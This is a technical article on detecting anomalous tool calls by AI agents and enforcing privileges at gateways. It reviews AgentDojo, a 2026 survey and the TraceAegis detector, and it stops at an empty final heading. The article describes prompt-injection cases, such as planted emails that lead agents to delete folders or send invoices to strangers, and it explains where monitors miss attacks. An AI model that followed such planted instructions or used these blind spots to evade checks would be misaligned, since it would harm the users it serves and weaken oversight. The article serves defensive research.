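# Execution-level anomaly detection and privilege enforcement for AI agents

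## How an agent acts and where its actions can be watched or stopped

An AI agent is a language model running in a program loop. The model calls tools, reads what they return and chooses its next step until it finishes its task or stops without finishing it. An agent that goes wrong may use those tools to send an email, delete a folder or pay a bill, whereas a chatbot would only produce bad text.

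Two kinds of safeguard deal with such actions directly. Execution-level anomaly detection flags a session or an action for departing from the agent's normal behaviour. Privilege enforcement uses a mechanism outside the model to stop an unauthorised action before it has any effect. A literature review of August 2026 reported that research has largely neglected both. Following one small task from start to finish helps show what they involve.

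### One task, from request to effect

Suppose an office worker asks an AI agent to summarise their inbox and forward the printing firm's invoice to accounts. The agent has four tools: one each for searching the inbox, reading a message, sending a message and deleting a message.

At this point an observer has only the worker's sentence, and there is nothing to stop yet. The sentence matters later because it is the best record of what the user wanted.

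The program that runs the loop, the client, combines the sentence with a list of the tools and passes both to the model. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the route from prompt to final reply into eight stages, and notes that the middle ones can repeat as the model plans, the client runs a tool, and the model reads the result and plans again. The model produces text, and a tool call is a piece of that text in a fixed format. Someone watching the client can read the call, along with any reasoning the model has written out. The call doesn't affect the inbox until the client runs it, so the client can still prevent the action by dropping the call.

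Many agents send their tool calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface that the AI company Anthropic published in 2024. The part of its specification that covers tool calls, *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), describes the exchange. The client requests a list of tools from a server, which returns each tool's name, description and argument schema. After the model picks a tool, the client sends the server the tool's name and the arguments (here the recipient, the text and the attachment). The server runs the tool and returns the result, which the client passes to the model. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a call. It requires servers to validate inputs and implement access controls.

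An operator can place a gateway, a program that all tool calls pass through, between the client and the server. An observer there can see every tool name, argument and response, and the gateway can refuse a call or remove a field from a response before the model reads it. The observer can't see the reason for a call, because the request doesn't include the worker's sentence. The order of events has also become harder to recover, because the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol removed protocol-level sessions and the header that identified them (changelog, *Key Changes*, 2026). An operator who wants an execution trace, the ordered record of an agent's calls, arguments and responses in one session, now has to link the calls some other way.

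Behind the gateway, the server is an ordinary operating-system process that reads the attachment from disk and opens a connection to a mail provider. An observer at this level sees the files, processes and connections, and the operating system can still refuse any of them. But the observer sees less of what the action means, because an encrypted connection to the mail provider looks much the same whoever will receive the invoice. For other tools, such as a command shell, the operating system gives the better view, because one call at the gateway can start dozens of processes and only the operating-system view shows what they do. If the server runs on another company's machines, the agent's operator cannot see its processes.

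Finally the message reaches a mailbox. Anyone with access to the mail logs can now find out what happened, but nobody can stop it. The firm can't take back a sent invoice the way it can restore a deleted folder from a backup.

In *Subjects, Not Authors*, Lee and Lee (2026) call the line between the model's decision and the event in the world the "execution boundary", and argue that enforcement is possible only there. They tested this on trade documents with protected fields. The fields reached the model in 105 of 105 cases when only the prompt told it to respect the protection, and in 0 of 105 when a constraint on the tool call enforced the protection. The paper is a preprint testing its own design, and the constraint covered only the fields its rule named, so sensitive values outside those fields got through in 7 of 7 cases. But a study of an MCP proxy that Lee and Lee cite found a similar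 pattern. Rates of unauthorised calls were 48.5–68.5% under instructions in the prompt, 4–37% when the prompt listed the allowed tools one by one, and 0% when the proxy removed the forbidden tools from the list the model received.

### Filtering, detecting, enforcing

In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that an agent reads, to make the agent act for the attacker. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which an agent searches some email and gets back a message claiming that the search failed and asking it to delete the "Project" folder to clear the cache. The attack works because language models operate on text and, as *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out, have no formal way of telling instructions from data. In the office worker's inbox, the planted text could ask the agent to send every invoice to an outside address.

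One response is to filter the input by checking messages for suspicious wording before the model reads them. The signals that Zhang and colleagues propose to monitor for prompt injection all describe the model's input. They include imperative phrases, unexpected fields in a tool's output, and the position of that output in the prompt. If the filter misses a hostile message, it cannot stop what the agent does next. It also cannot help when an agent does damage without being prompted by hostile text.

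Execution-level anomaly detection examines what an agent does and ignores the wording of the text it handles. Suppose an agent has sent one invoice to accounts on each of two hundred mornings, and today it is sending thirty to an unknown recipient. A detector can flag the change without knowing its cause, but the value of the alert depends on where the detector sits. At the gateway, it may be able to hold the call, whereas a detector that reads the logs overnight raises the alert after the invoices have been sent.

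Enforcement needs a policy, an explicit rule about which actions are allowed, with which arguments and under which conditions. Suppose the rule is that this agent may send invoices to accounts and nobody else. The gateway checks the call against the rule and refuses it, regardless of how persuasive the planted text was or whether the call is usual.

Detection and enforcement can both end in a blocked call, but detection looks for unusual behavior, while enforcement checks whether the policy permits an action. Suppose the worker asks the agent in December to forward all forty of the year's invoices to accounts. The policy permits every message, but a detector may well flag the session because it looks like nothing the agent has done before. A forbidden action can also look normal. Suppose a firm's agent has copied in an outside bookkeeper on every invoice for a year. On Friday the firm ends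 the bookkeeper's contract and changes the policy to forbid this, but on Monday the agent copies in the bookkeeper again. Nothing in the trace is unusual, so a detector trained on the past year's sessions would treat the violation as normal.

Other harmful actions are both permitted and normal. If the attacker sends a forged invoice in the printing firm's name and the agent forwards it to accounts, the call satisfies the policy and fits the history. Lee and Lee raise, but do not solve, the related problem that individually permitted steps can combine to produce a forbidden outcome. They note that a stateless evaluator, which judges each action separately, cannot detect a plan.

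### What the older ideas assumed

Anomaly detection and privilege enforcement both predate AI agents. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should operate with only the privileges the job requires. An agent that summarises and forwards mail, for example, does not need the delete tool. The paper also set out complete mediation, which means that the system checks every access for authority, and fail-safe defaults, which means that it refuses any access that no rule permits. A gateway is a natural place to apply both, provided that no action can bypass it.

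Saltzer and Schroeder also discussed "compromise recording", the use of mechanisms that reliably record a breach instead of preventing it. They wrote that computer systems rarely relied on it because discovery is hard to guarantee once security has failed, and because a clever attacker can undo the records. The same concern applies to any agent with write access to its own logs.

Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987) described a general way to detect intrusions from recorded activity: build a statistical profile of each user's normal behavior, and treat a departure from it as a possible intrusion. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996), Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues applied the same idea to programs. They traced system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system (to open a file, for example). They then slid a short window along each trace and recorded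 which calls followed which, and at what distance. Any combination absent from the record of normal behavior counted as a mismatch.

For the mail program sendmail, Forrest and colleagues built the record of normal behavior from 112 test messages, which generated over 1.5 million system calls. With a window of six calls, the record had only about 1,500 entries, and further normal runs produced essentially no mismatches. Successful attacks on sendmail produced mismatch rates between 0.3% and 5.3% with a window of eleven. The study set no alarm threshold, so these figures show a difference between attacks and normal runs but do not give an error rate. They also expected to miss some intrusions, such as an intruder using another person's account. An agent acting on a planted instruction is close to that case, because it works with valid credentials through its ordinary tools.

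Forrest and colleagues attribute sendmail's regularity to the fact that the code of most programs is static, with system calls at fixed places in it. An agent's loop is also static code, but the order of its tool calls is not fixed, because the model chooses each call based on the request and the contents of the last message.

Applying the method to the inbox shows the difference. If it records only which call directly follows which, a normal session of search, read, read, send gives three known pairs (search–read, read–read, read–send). An injected session that runs search, read, read, send, send contains one unknown pair, send–send, so the method flags it. It also flags a legitimate session in which the worker wanted two invoices forwarded. Recording more normal sessions would remove that false alarm, but two sends in a row would then count as normal in the injected session too. An attack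 that changes only the recipient leaves the sequence unchanged, so the method misses it. Forrest and colleagues deliberately ignored argument values to see how well the simple version would work, and it worked well for sendmail. For an email agent, though, the recipient may be all that distinguishes the assigned task from theft.

### Measuring detectors and blockers

Suppose a detector has read 1,000 sessions, 50 of them attacks. The counts are invented.

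| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack sessions | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless sessions | 95 | 855 | 950 |

Recall is the share of real attacks that the detector flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless sessions that it flags, here 95 of 950, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged sessions that are attacks, here 40 of 135, or about 30%, so an analyst who opens an alert will usually find a harmless session. If attacks were rarer, precision would be lower still, even with the same recall and false-positive rate.

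Most detectors give each session a score and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold that somebody has to choose. AUROC evaluates the scores without a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless session, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. If two attacks score 0.9 and 0.6 and two harmless sessions score 0.7 and 0.2, the attack scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.75.

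Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. If 20 of the 50 attacks leaked an invoice, the rate is 40%. A detector that reads the logs afterwards can't lower that rate, even with perfect recall, but a system that blocks actions can. Because a gateway that refuses every call would bring the rate to 0%, studies of blocking also have to report how many legitimate tasks the agent still completes.

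### The AgentDojo benchmark

Much of the testing of such systems uses AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues built. It simulates four applications with working state: a workspace with email, calendar and files, a Slack team chat, a travel agency and a bank. Its first version has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 injection tasks, which are attackers' goals, such as sending money to their own account. Pairing every user task with every injection task in the same application gives 629 security tests (40 × 6 for the workspace, 21 × 5 for Slack, 20 × 7 for travel and 16 × 9 for banking). In each test, the attacker's text is placed where the agent is likely to read it, such as in an email body.

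Ordinary code then checks the application's state to see whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it completed the attacker's. The benchmark doesn't use a language model as a judge, because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge. It reports the share of user tasks solved without an attack, the share solved under attack with no adversarial side effects, and the attack success rate.

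The original experiments compared an input filter with a crude form of least privilege. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, carried out the attacker's task in 47.7% of tests when the planted message addressed both the user and the model by name. A classifier that scanned every tool output for injections raised too many false alarms and made the agent much less useful. A tool filter worked better. The model chose the tools required for the task before reading any untrusted data, then lost access to the rest, and attack success fell to 7.5%. Many of the user tasks only require reading data, so the filter can remove the write tools that the attacker needs.

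The filter fails when the agent can't know in advance which tools it will need. It also fails when the tools needed for the task are enough to carry out the attack, which Debenedetti and colleagues found in 17% of the tests. The office worker's request is an example of the second case, because forwarding an invoice and stealing one both use the send tool. Telling them apart would require a rule about the recipient.

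The models in those experiments are out of date, but the benchmark is still in use. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran it on 13 models from six providers. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts over 900 task combinations, up from 629 in the first version, so results from different years may not come from the same tests. A more basic limitation for anomaly detection is that the benchmark's tasks are hand-written and each starts from a clean context, whereas a detector in an office would have to learn what is normal from months of somebody's real mail.

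## The 2026 literature review that found the gap

Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026) claim in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* that research has neglected both safeguards. They posted the paper as a preprint in August 2026, while it was under review at *ACM Computing Surveys*. Their claim depends on how they searched the literature, so this section describes their method before their finding.

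### The search and the counts

Hossain and colleagues followed PRISMA 2020, a standard set of guidelines for systematic reviews. They searched six databases (IEEE Xplore, the ACM Digital Library, arXiv, Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar) for work that combined a term for agents with a term for security, and excluded other kinds of agent, such as game-playing ones. They screened 743 records and kept 85 papers from 2023 to 2025, 62 of them from 2025. One reviewer classified most of the papers. A second independently classified 15 of them, and the two agreed on the type of vulnerability 94% of the time.

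The review divides an agent into four layers. In the office worker's inbox example, the perception layer takes in the request and the mail, the "brain" layer plans what to do, and the action layer runs the search and send tools. The interaction layer handles communication with other agents and access to shared memory. Of the 85 papers, 56 deal with vulnerabilities in the perception layer, 35 with the brain layer, 24 with the interaction layer and 4 with the action layer. Some papers cover more than one layer. Forty-seven of the papers present attacks, 12 present defences, and the other 26 are surveys or frameworks.

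The difference between 56 and 4 arises partly because Hossain and colleagues assign each vulnerability to the layer where the attack originates. A planted email that makes an agent send thirty invoices to a stranger therefore belongs to the perception layer, even though the harm happens in the action layer. The figure of 4 is also hard to reproduce, because they cite nine different works in the action-layer rows of their own table of attack types.

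### The wording of the finding

In section 5.3, on detecting attacks while an agent runs, Hossain and colleagues write that none of the approaches they reviewed "directly tackle" anomaly detection at the execution level. The closest is monitoring tool use, which they credit to one paper without naming it at that point. They also report "a lack of constraint and boundary enforcement for the level of privilege".

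The review also rates how well existing detection methods cover each kind of attack. The table below gives these ratings, with short explanations added where an attack's name is not self-explanatory.

| Attack | Detection approach | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection (direct, in the user's prompt) | Input filtering, prompt validation | Well-studied |
| Adversarial input (text or images altered to mislead the model) | Input sanitisation, robustness checks | Well-studied |
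| Jailbreaking (talking the model out of its safety rules) | Output filtering, policy checks | Well-studied |
| Indirect prompt injection (in content the agent retrieves) | Context validation | Moderate |
| RAG poisoning (false text in a document store the agent searches) | Knowledge filtering | Moderate |
| Goal hijacking | Behaviour monitoring | Limited |
| Memory poisoning | Retrieval validation | Limited |
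| Tool manipulation (calls to the wrong tool, or misuse of the right one) | Tool-use monitoring | Limited |
| Code injection (the agent runs an attacker's code) | Execution monitoring | Limited |
| Message injection (tampering with messages between agents) | Communication validation | Limited |
| Agent impersonation | Context-based identity checks | Limited |
| Environment manipulation | Input validation | Limited |
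| Sandbox escape (code breaks out of its isolated environment) | None identified | None |

"Limited" means few or indirect approaches, and "None" means that the reviewers found no dedicated mechanism. All three well-studied attacks work through what the model reads, and the standard defense is some kind of filter. A separate list of ten detection methods also focuses on input, with six methods at the perception stage and none at the action stage.

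### Why there are so few methods

Probably the most important reason Hossain and colleagues give is that defences take more resources to test than attacks. A researcher can publish a jailbreak with a list of prompts and access to a model's API, the interface through which programs send it text, but testing a defence against harmful tool calls requires a working agent, tools it can use and an environment for those tools to change. Hossain and colleagues add that academic incentives favour a new attack over a modest improvement to a defence.

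Work on prompts also started earlier, because security research on language models began with chatbots, where the prompt was the obvious thing to attack. Datasets for prompt injection and jailbreaking existed before any for agents, so later researchers used them.

The field still lacks adequate benchmarks for defences. Hossain and colleagues list eight datasets on agent security, but they found no agreed protocol for comparing defences. One of the eight, AgentDojo, makes enforcement much easier to test, since anyone can put a blocking system in front of its simulated tools and count the attacks that get through. Anomaly detection also needs a large stock of normal sessions to learn from. In *TraceAegis*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) criticised existing benchmarks for concentrating on explicit prompt injection and largely overlooking subtler anomalies in execution. *TrajAD* (2026), which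 appeared four months later, still reports a lack of datasets that contrast normal runs with anomalous ones. Both teams built their own datasets, which was reasonable, but each detector therefore faced anomalies chosen by its own designers, and the two scores can't be compared.

A shortage of records makes matters worse. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on AgentOps*, reviewed how people operate and maintain agent systems. They report that these systems have insufficient logs, traces and metrics compared with microservices, which are applications built from many small programs that call one another. They also list 17 monitoring tools and say all of them collect both logs and traces, so the most likely explanation for the shortage is that companies can record what their agents do but outside researchers can't get the records. An agent's trace includes the inputs and outputs of each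 step. For the office worker's agent, that includes the mail itself, which few firms would publish. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar obstacle in closed-source deployments, where outsiders can't check where the material in a model's context came from. They ask cloud providers to give researchers a limited view.

The neglect may also come partly from what operations engineers look for. Wang and colleagues spend only a few lines on detecting faulty function calls, because such calls return an error message immediately. That is true only of calls that fail. If an agent mails an invoice to a thief, the call succeeds and returns no error.

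The hardest problem is deciding what counts as normal. An agent's tool calls are less regular than sendmail's system calls, and Wang and colleagues point out that agents act stochastically, so two runs of the same request may leave different traces. Researchers also disagree about what an anomaly is. Wang and colleagues define it as anything before, during or after execution that interrupts a task or prevents the agent from completing it effectively. *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) checks whether an agent's behaviour fits its declared role. Liu and colleagues check whether a sequence of tool calls fits earlier ones and is a sensible way to do the task.

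Suppose the office agent forwards the invoice to accounts, as asked, and sends a second copy to a stranger. The agent has completed its task, so on a strict reading of Wang and colleagues' definition nothing anomalous has happened, although they do list attacks as a category of anomaly. Whether the second copy violates the agent's role depends on how carefully the role was written. "Handles the worker's mail" would allow it. A comparison with past sessions would flag it if the agent had never sent two copies before. So whether it is true that "nobody detects execution-level anomalies" can depend on the definition of anomaly.

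### Detectors that already existed

The first counterexample is a system that He and colleagues posted in May 2025. Hossain and colleagues cite it in section 5.3 itself, as an example of monitoring for unexpected sequences of tool calls, and it is probably the unnamed paper they call closest.

The system of He and colleagues represents a group of cooperating agents as a graph, with agents and tools as nodes and the messages and tool calls between them as edges. Before a run, the graph shows every path that the design allows. During the run, a monitor that is itself a language-model agent updates the graph with what happens. It labels nodes and edges that look wrong, such as an agent that calls a tool outside its permissions or a message that changes the details of a task without authority. The monitor can then raise an alert, rewrite a message or intervene in another way.

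This is anomaly detection on execution in the ordinary sense, but there is little evidence that it works. He and colleagues tried it on two cases, an email assistant and Microsoft's general-purpose Magentic-One system, and left larger benchmarks for later. Two case studies can't establish a recall or a false-positive rate. The monitor also checks agents against declared roles and security policies, whereas Denning's detector learned a statistical profile from past activity. The sentence in section 5.3 is defensible as a description of the 85 papers if "directly" means a learned profile of normal tool use with measured error rates, but Hossain and colleagues don't say that it does.

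The sentence is wrong as a description of the field. In October 2025, Liu and colleagues posted a detector that learns an agent's normal workflows from recorded tool calls and flags sessions that depart from them. This is execution-level anomaly detection in the full sense, and it appeared within the review's window, but it is missing from the reference list. The list also omits GUARDIAN, which Wang and colleagues had listed as a detector of security anomalies in August 2025. GUARDIAN compresses and reconstructs a graph of the agents in a system, then uses the reconstruction scores to locate possible anomalies. It fits the finding less closely than the tool-call detector because it focuses mainly on how agents depend on one another.

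Late indexing may explain why the search missed the tool-call detector. Unusual vocabulary is a less likely reason, since the detector's abstract discusses agents and attacks. Hossain and colleagues warn that databases may not have adequately indexed work published from the last quarter of 2024 onwards. That period makes up more than a third of the review's three-year window and includes all of 2025, when most of the papers it reviewed appeared. The search was therefore weakest for the period when new detectors were most likely to appear.

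### Errors in the counts

The number of defence studies changes during the review. Hossain and colleagues count 12 when they first compare attacks with defences, but 17 in the chapter on mitigation, where they list 12 detection studies and 5 on mitigation only. Their list of open problems then compares 10 detection methods with 52 attacks, although they had earlier counted 47 attack papers. The figure of 17 can't be right if each paper belongs to one category, because 47 attack papers, 17 defence papers and 26 surveys or frameworks add up to 90, which is more than the 85 papers in the corpus. Their percentages for paper quality fit a corpus of 87 better than one of 85, so some of the figures may come from an earlier draft.

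The references have problems too. In the list of detection methods, the citation for a tool called Adversarial Prompt Shield leads to *Ignore Previous Prompt*, a paper about attack techniques.

None of this changes the general picture that attacks outnumber defences, by between 2.8 to 1 and 5.2 to 1 depending on which of these figures is used. The errors matter more for the finding in section 5.3. A claim that no paper in a corpus does something can be wrong because of a single misread paper, and one reviewer did most of the reading.

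### The claim about enforcement

The claim that privilege enforcement is lacking is weaker than the claim about detection. Liu and colleagues divide existing defences into two broad classes, external enforcement and attempts to make the model itself more robust. Zhang and colleagues cite seven works on policy enforcement, six from 2025 and one from 2024. The review does not cite two of these, ShieldAgent and IPIGuard. It also does not cite two other systems from 2025: Progent, which checks tool calls against written privilege rules, and CaMeL, which attaches permissions to the data that a call uses.

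The claim also seems inconsistent with the review's own chapter on mitigation. Hossain and colleagues group policy engines, which control which tools an agent may call and under what conditions, with sandboxes and rate limits as "runtime controls". They rate the effectiveness of these controls as "High (strong containment)", and that of input and output filtering as only "Moderate". They also report that 70% of the defence studies use some form of runtime control, which would be about 12 of the 17. If so many studies constrain what agents do, and the constraints work well, it is hard to see how enforcement can be lacking.

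One way to resolve this is to distinguish containment from privilege. A sandbox can keep the office agent's code away from the rest of the firm's computers and still let the agent mail an invoice to anybody, because sending mail is what the tool is for. On this reading, the sandbox contains the damage well, but nobody has restricted the send tool. This explanation works for sandboxes but not for policy engines, whose purpose is to set such restrictions.

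The high rating may also be too generous. Hossain and colleagues say that empirical studies confirm the value of sandboxing, but they name none at that point. When they discuss how to evaluate runtime controls, they cite a 2010 access-control paper, which predates language-model agents. In their summary of defences, they mark one set of runtime security controls "Not validated". According to their coverage table, no dedicated method exists for detecting a sandbox escape, so an operator who relied on this containment might not find out when it had failed.

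The claim makes most sense as a remark about practice. He and colleagues write that authentication and authorisation of tool access "are not enforced in real practice". They say this in passing and give no figures, so it is informed opinion, not a measurement. It could be true even though a dozen research prototypes exist, because firms may use none of them.

### What is left of the claim

A weaker claim than the one in section 5.3 holds for 2025. Researchers had put far more work into filtering what agents read than into monitoring what they do. The few execution-level detectors were new, and their designers had tested them on their own cases or data. Privilege enforcement was further along, with several working designs, but nobody had shown that they were widely used.

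The review is dated August 2026 but covers literature only up to December 2025, so it is poor evidence of whether the gap still exists in late 2026. In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues still called the monitoring of deployed systems largely underexplored, which supports the review. In the same month, *TrajAD* added another method for finding anomalies in agents' runs and claimed to be the first systematic study of "procedural anomalies", the errors that agents make in intermediate steps. At least one execution-level detector existed ten months before the review came out, so the review does not show that none exists. The review also has no data on whether such detectors work on sessions that their designers neither wrote nor selected.

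## TraceAegis: learning normal workflows from tool calls

TraceAegis is the tool-call detector that Hossain and colleagues overlooked. Liu and colleagues at the National University of Singapore and the financial technology company Ant Group built it on the principle that Forrest and colleagues used for sendmail, but it also reads each tool call's inputs and outputs.

The main example is a clinic agent that takes a patient's description of their symptoms and returns a checklist for each department the patient should visit. One tool lists the symptom keywords the system accepts, and another recommends departments based on the keywords the agent picks. Each of the 18 departments, such as orthopaedics or psychiatry, has its own MCP server with a tool that returns its checklist.

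A gateway between the agent and these servers records each tool's input, its output and the order of the calls, which is all the data TraceAegis needs. Liu and colleagues chose this data because an operator often can't see an agent's prompts or reasoning. The drawback is that the detector receives only the parts of the patient's account that the agent passes to a tool.

### Structural and semantic anomalies

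Liu and colleagues call the sequence of tool calls an execution path, P, and define a normal one as follows:

Normal(P) = Struc(P) ∧ Sem(P)

The sign ∧ means "and". Struc(P) is true if the agent used its tools in an order that fits earlier normal traces, and Sem(P) is true if the contents of the calls make sense together. A path that fails either condition is abnormal.

Suppose a patient reports ankle pain and psychological distress. The agent normally calls the keyword tool, then the recommendation tool, then orthopaedics and psychiatry. If it calls orthopaedics before looking up any keywords, the anomaly is structural because the call breaks the usual order.

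Suppose a patient has foot pain. The agent looks up the keywords, asks for a recommendation and fetches the checklist for the ear, nose and throat department. It makes the same sequence of calls for patients with sore throats, so the order is normal. The anomaly is semantic, because that department doesn't treat foot pain. A detector that ignored arguments, as Forrest and colleagues' did, would miss it.

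### From recorded traces to rules

The patient with ankle pain and psychological distress could also go to psychiatry first, and either order is acceptable. A detector that stored whole traces would raise false alarms until it had seen the departments in every order. TraceAegis avoids these false alarms by sorting the tools into levels, with level 1 at the top.

The algorithm first assigns each tool a level equal to its earliest position in any normal trace. The keyword tool comes first and the recommendation tool second. Orthopaedics comes third in one trace and fourth in another, so it goes on level 3, as does psychiatry. The algorithm then rechecks the traces, moving tools up where a trace's order conflicts with the current levels, until nothing changes. It treats tools on the same level as interchangeable.

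TraceAegis next cuts each trace into "execution units", each containing one tool from each level. The four-call trace becomes two units: keywords–recommendation–orthopaedics and keywords–recommendation–psychiatry. A trace that calls the two departments in the opposite order produces the same two units.

A language model then writes a rule for each unit. It is prompted to give the unit's main behaviour, such as "go to cardiology", and one set of conditions from each tool call. In the paper's example, one call records a knee symptom and a second then suggests orthopaedics, which produces the rule that knee pain leads to orthopaedics.

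Finally, the model merges the rules from units with the same tool sequence. If another patient went to orthopaedics with arm pain, the merged rule accepts knee pain or arm pain. The model is prompted to keep the conditions found in most instances and remove outliers, so it may drop a rare but legitimate reason for visiting a department.

To check a new trace, TraceAegis splits it into units and checks whether each one appeared in earlier traces. The trace that starts with orthopaedics fails this check. The foot-pain trace passes because its unit appeared in earlier traces, so it moves on to the semantic check. A language model then compares the trace's conditions with the rule for the ear, nose and throat department and flags the trace because foot pain doesn't match the rule.

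The matching is lenient, since two sets of conditions match if any item in one resembles any item in the other, whatever else they contain. This makes sense for patients who describe the same pain in different words, but it could be dangerous for the office worker's email agent. If the agent sent an invoice to accounts and to a stranger in one call, the call might match because accounts is a familiar recipient.

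The semantic check also exposes a language model to tool responses that an attacker may have written, and Liu and colleagues don't test attacks on it. The prompt they print for this check shows that TraceAegis needs a language model at detection time, although *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) lists it as needing none.

### The benchmark and the detection scores

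Liu and colleagues built a benchmark, TraceAegis-Bench, from the clinic agent and a procurement agent for a car manufacturer. The procurement agent takes a purchase request, such as one for a laptop, finds the responsible division, sorts the request by budget, chooses a sourcing method and submits a proposal.

The researchers generated 1,300 benign and 300 abnormal traces for each agent. In 150 of the abnormal traces, the sequence of calls is unfamiliar, for example because the user told the agent to search the disk for sensitive files or a tool's response contained planted instructions. In the other 150, the sequence is familiar but the content is wrong. For example, the clinic's recommendation tool might send a patient with back pain to psychiatry, or the procurement agent might send a supplier audit, which is a service, to the equipment division.

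The researchers tested five language models, first asking each to judge the traces on its own and then using it inside TraceAegis. Their main measure is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 1 for a perfect detector. On the clinic agent, TraceAegis scored from 0.814 with Gemma-3-27B to 0.965 with DeepSeek-V3, and all five models did better inside TraceAegis than on their own.

TraceAegis improved detection most on traces with a familiar sequence of tool calls but wrong content. GPT-OSS-120B found 13 of the procurement agent's 150 such traces on its own and 130 with TraceAegis. TraceAegis found only 64 with Gemma-3-27B, so it still depends heavily on the model that writes and checks the rules.

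### The false-positive rate

Liu and colleagues don't state a false-positive rate, but it can be estimated from their other figures. With GPT-OSS-120B on the clinic agent, recall was 0.970, so TraceAegis flagged 291 of the 300 abnormal traces. Precision was 0.927, so those 291 made up 92.7% of all the traces it flagged. It therefore flagged about 314 traces, including about 23 false alarms.

The number of benign traces in the test is also missing, but it can be estimated from the accuracy, which was 0.947. The 9 missed anomalies and 23 false alarms make 32 errors, which gives that accuracy if the test had 600 traces. The test must therefore have used about 300 benign traces, probably with the other 1,000 kept for learning. (With all 1,300 in the test, accuracy would have been 0.98.) That makes the false-positive rate about 23 in 300, or roughly 8%, though this is calculated from rounded figures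 and is not a published result. If attacks were rare, false alarms at that rate would far outnumber real alerts.

The same arithmetic works for the other models. Each cell in the table below gives the figure for the model judging alone, then the figure for TraceAegis using that model. The false alarms are estimates out of about 300 benign traces.

| Model | Clinic F1 | Clinic false alarms | Procurement F1 | Procurement false alarms |
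|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.666 → 0.814 | 157 → 108 | 0.512 → 0.739 | 2 → 65 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.865 → 0.948 | 6 → 23 | 0.648 → 0.936 | 7 → 18 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 0.670 → 0.897 | 47 → 47 | 0.543 → 0.922 | 14 → 3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.843 → 0.942 | 35 → 26 | 0.846 → 0.906 | 8 → 37 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.850 → 0.965 | 15 → 10 | 0.842 → 0.932 | 12 → 21 |

F1 rose in every case, but the number of false alarms also rose in five of the ten. GPT-OSS-120B produced almost four times as many false alarms on the clinic agent inside TraceAegis as it did alone. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a missed attack does and who has to read the alerts. The F1 scores aren't enough to decide this, because F1 weights precision and recall equally and the test has as many abnormal traces as normal ones.

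### What the ablation shows

In an ablation, researchers remove parts of a system to see what each contributes. Without the hierarchy of tools, F1 with GPT-OSS-120B fell from 0.948 to 0.499, and accuracy fell to 0.420, which is worse than guessing and much worse than the 0.878 that the same model achieved with no rules.

Liu and colleagues give an example in which the language model had no hierarchy to split the traces. It combined visits to gynaecology, gastroenterology and oncology into a single rule, and left oncology out of one of the rule's conditions. Rules drawn from whole traces seem to do more harm than good, so splitting the traces is probably the paper's most important idea.

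The other ablation is harder to interpret. Removing the semantic rules lowered F1 with GPT-OSS-120B only to 0.892, with recall at 0.920. But half of the abnormal traces have sequences that TraceAegis has seen before, and the structural check passes those by definition, so it could not have found many more than half of the anomalies alone. Something else must have detected the others, most likely the language model's own judgement of each unit, so the test doesn't show how much the structural check can do alone.

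### The company red-team test

Liu and colleagues also tried TraceAegis at a technology company, on an agent that searches code for vulnerabilities. The company's red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, had injected malicious operations into the agent. The agent normally collects context, preprocesses it, analyses the code, runs checks to verify its findings, and writes a report.

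In one attack, the red team hid instructions in a configuration file in a code repository. After fetching the file, the agent wrote the report before verifying the findings. In another, the red team replaced an ordinary link to code with a script that opened an outside connection. TraceAegis detected both the change in the order of the steps in the first attack and the change in their content in the second.

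Overall, TraceAegis found 132 of 140 crafted path anomalies, or 94.3%. This figure is recall, because all 140 cases were anomalies, although Liu and colleagues call it accuracy. They don't report how many of the agent's normal sessions TraceAegis flagged, so we can't tell whether it would raise too many false alarms for the company to use. The test shows that the method can work on an agent that TraceAegis's designers didn't build for their own benchmark, although this agent also follows a mostly fixed sequence of stages.

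### Agents without a fixed workflow

The office worker's email agent has no such sequence. On most mornings it searches the inbox, reads a message and sends one. Suppose one day the worker dictates a message first and then asks the agent to find and read another, so the order is send, search, read. Given these two traces, the published algorithm moves all three tools to the top level, treats them as interchangeable and cuts every trace into single-call units. The structural check therefore ignores order after one harmless variation.

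*Skynet* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides some outside evidence of this weakness. It compares TraceAegis with its own detector, using normal sessions from household, science and web-shopping tasks as training data. At a false-positive rate of 3.38%, TraceAegis found 96.4% of the anomalies in Agent-SafetyBench, a set of adversarial safety tests, and 94.5% of those in AgentErrorBench, which contains ordinary failures. On ATBench, which covers eight sources of risk and fourteen kinds of failure, it found only 34.6%. The ATBench anomalies should have been easier to spot because they came from a different collection from the normal sessions.

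This comparison also has problems. Zhang, Yu and colleagues were promoting a competing system, and they gave every baseline the same graphs of the sessions instead of gateway logs. TraceAegis may therefore have had less text for its semantic rules than in its designers' tests.

*Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) reports a similar pattern for another system that learns permitted tool sequences and argument limits from benign traces. Attacks succeeded 2.2% of the time in three structured workflows and 5.6% of the time across all five scenarios. If the five scenarios are weighted equally, the other two averaged about 11%.

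### Synthetic anomalies, finished traces and old habits

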